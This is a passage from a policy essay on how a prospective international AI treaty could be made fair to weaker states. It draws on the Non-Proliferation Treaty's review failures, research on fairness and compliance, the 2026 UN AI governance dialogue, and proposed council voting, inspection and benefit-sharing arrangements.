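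The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires its members to keep their existing inspection agreements, and its supporters stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra 2026) still describes the NPT as one of the most widely observed security agreements. Only North Korea has left the NPT, and its dispute was more with the United States and the inspectors than with the disarmament obligation in Article VI.

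The members have agreed on much less at their five-yearly reviews. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* recounts three failures in a row. The United States blocked agreement in 2015 and Russia did in 2022. In May 2026 the United States insisted on language faulting Iran, which Iran refused to accept. Iran also complained that the text no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under international inspection. According to Inter Press Service, the final draft had already weakened the language on the nuclear powers' own obligations. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, concludes that governments still praise the treaty but do little to carry it out.

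This record suggests that weak states will put up with a lot of unfairness, but they might tolerate less of it in an AI treaty. Most countries benefit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty whatever the great powers do, because it keeps their neighbours from getting nuclear weapons. Brazil gains if Argentina has none, even if the United States has thousands. The AI systems that most threaten Brazil would be in the United States and China, so a treaty that restrained only Argentina would be worth little to Brazil.

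### Does unfairness lead to cheating or to protest?

Matthew Kroenig tested the nuclear version of this question in *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-proliferation* (2016). Using data from 1945 to 2011, he found no link between the size of the American arsenal and other states' behaviour, including their decisions to seek the bomb. But arsenal size is a crude measure of unfairness, and governments may care more about broken promises than about warhead numbers.

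Fairness seems to help peace agreements last. In *Distributive Justice and the Durability of Peace Agreements* (2011), Daniel Druckman and Cecilia Albin coded 16 settlements from the early 1990s for principles of justice and followed each for five years. Difficult conflicts did less damage to an agreement when justice was central to its terms, and equal treatment explained most of the effect. But the sample is small, and negotiators may have found it easier to agree on equal terms where peace was already likely to last.

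For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts legitimate reported obeying the law more, even after he accounted for their fear of punishment. Fair procedures shaped people's views of legitimacy more than favourable results did. But Tyler relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, and findings about individuals may not apply to governments.

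*Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma* (2010), by Nikos Nikiforakis, Hans-Theo Normann and Brian Wallace, tested a form of unequal enforcement in an experiment. Players decided how much to pay into a common fund and could then spend money to punish each other, but some players' punishments did more damage. Groups with unequal power cooperated about as well as groups with equal power. The strong players paid in about as much as the weak ones but ended up richer. This resembles a treaty whose strongest members obey it without much fear of punishment, but it doesn't show how weak members react when the strong cheat.

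Judging by real institutions, states that resent a treaty usually withhold some help before they leave it. Until 2022 every suspect the International Criminal Court had publicly charged was African. In 2015 South Africa let Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, fly home from Johannesburg despite the court's warrant for his arrest. South Africa and the Gambia later announced that they would leave the court but changed their minds, while Burundi left in 2017.

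Brazil obeys the Non-Proliferation Treaty but refuses the stricter inspections of the Additional Protocol. In its 2008 defence strategy, it said it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. It also wants to protect its enrichment technology, so principle may not be its only motive. This kind of refusal would badly weaken an AI treaty, because members would have to keep accepting tighter rules as algorithms improved.

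### What other governments want from AI rules

In 2026 governments outside the two leading powers had their first chance to discuss AI rules together at the UN. A scientific panel of 40 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, published its first report on 1 July. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first AI forum to include all 193 UN members, though CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries.

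Developing countries complained mostly about their lack of influence and access. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, said that AI governance can't succeed if only the most technologically capable shape it, and called the UN the most legitimate forum. The group also spoke for China, so this was not only the view of outsiders. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, said in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that discussions would be legitimate only if the Global South had an equal voice. It asked for a global AI fund, compulsory technology transfer and support for open-source AI.

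Few of these governments were asking for a ceiling on training. Tanner and colleagues report that in more than 1,500 written submissions to the organisers, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists areas of agreement on development, technological divides, human rights and cooperation, but none on enforcing limits. Open-source AI could conflict with a strict limit, because nobody can recall a model that anyone may download.

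Richer middle powers have mixed aims as well. At the General Assembly in September, President Macron wanted every region to be able to audit the AI it uses, but also said France would join the race to build frontier models, as Xinhua reported. Brazil's President Lula condemned technology companies for bypassing the UN. Chatham House thinks middle powers have become less keen on strict rules because they worry about losing access to the technology.

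The UN bodies are not ready to run a treaty. The panel's leaders refused to recommend policies because they feared politicising its evidence. Its mandate lasts three years, and the General Assembly has authorised only one more meeting of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Vocabulary is also a problem. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that Washington calls all AI "super intelligence", which makes the term useless for marking a point at which stricter checks should begin.

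### Remedies and what they would cost the great powers

The most obvious remedy is to stop an accused state from voting on its own case. The League of Nations had such a rule, and in December 1939 its Council expelled the Soviet Union, one of its permanent members, for invading Finland. The verdict was clear but had little practical effect. The war went on until March 1940, and Finland lost territory. A great power that accepted such a rule would risk an official finding that it cheated. Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept this on a two-member council, where its rival would be the only judge. They might accept it on a larger council if the vote settled only the facts and left penalties for separate negotiation.

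Council seats for other states would make recusal much safer. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying gases, which both great powers have joined, two-thirds of the members voting can tighten the limits if they include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. An AI council could have two seats for the leading powers and nine for other states, and require a majority of each group. If China were the accused and couldn't vote, a finding against it would need the United States and five of the nine others, so neither Washington nor the other states could convict China alone.

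This would take away each great power's veto over findings about itself and much of its secrecy. The present American government would surely refuse, because it is hostile to global schemes for controlling AI. China has more reason to be interested because developing countries often support it, but it would worry about how many of the nine seats went to American allies.

The council could also allow inspections to go ahead unless a large majority objected, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The United States and China have accepted that rule for weapons they had agreed to give up. They value AI companies' secrets far more, so they would insist on limits to what inspectors could see. They might let inspectors count chips and check cables, but would be unlikely to let them examine model weights.

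If the strongest states were inspected on equal terms, the United States would bear the largest burden. If inspectors allocated 200 visits a year in proportion to computing power, about 150 would be in the United States, 30 in China and 20 everywhere else. Washington would probably demand the same number of visits for itself and China, which would leave a larger share of American sites uninspected. Both governments would also prefer each other's inspectors to a team from many countries. A few observers from other states could join those visits and confirm the result, with little extra risk to commercial secrets. Bello proposes that Canada and the EU demand information about unreleased models. These are often the most capable models, and an AI treaty that covered only products on sale would miss them.

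Guaranteed access to AI is the remedy great powers could most easily afford. An H100 chip costs about $31,000, so giving 100 countries the use of 1,000 chips each in monitored data centres would cost roughly $3 billion, plus buildings and electricity. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026, so the chips would cost about 0.6% of that. The United States and China already compete to supply other countries with AI, and both might see guaranteed access as a cheap way to gain support.

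*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal study of AI agents designed to obey treaties, identifies a hurdle for AI agreements: promises to share benefits must be enforced over time. A country that had given up its own AI programme could do little if Washington later cut off its access. Suppliers could reduce this risk by placing the chips in neutral countries before the limits took effect. Even then, access would only compensate weak states for unequal enforcement and would not make an American or Chinese project any safer.

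Weak states also need protection against attacks based on false or exaggerated evidence. Under the MIRI draft, the council reviews an attack afterwards, and the attacker may be one of its two members. An independent panel of judges and scientists could review attacks better if it had a deadline of a few weeks. Without a deadline, a ruling may come far too late. The International Court of Justice did not rule on the United States' 1987 and 1988 attacks on Iranian oil platforms until 2003, when it found that they were not justified but awarded Iran nothing.

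The treaty could require an attacker to pay for the damage if the panel found no forbidden project. Paying would matter little to a great power, which would object much more to showing its intelligence to foreigners. The United States would almost certainly reject any requirement to get permission before an attack. It might tolerate a review afterwards, with some evidence heard in private, if this made allies more willing to help. The UN's scientific panel would be a poor choice to conduct the review, since it avoids even recommending policy.

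Expiry dates would give weak states a regular chance to bargain. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties that create global institutions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 the nuclear powers wanted to make it permanent. Other members agreed in return for several promises, including one to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear tests. The United States and China signed the test ban in 1996 but have not ratified it. Because the Non-Proliferation Treaty is now permanent, other states can no longer threaten to let it lapse.

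Great powers often accept expiry dates in treaties because they like to keep their options open. But an expiry date on an AI limit could be disastrous, since each side would prepare to race as the date approached. It would be safer to make the limit permanent and let the great powers' privileges expire. For instance, their special seats on the council could end after five years unless two-thirds of the other members voted to renew them. Washington and Beijing would dislike this much more than an ordinary expiry date, because they would have to satisfy other countries to keep control.
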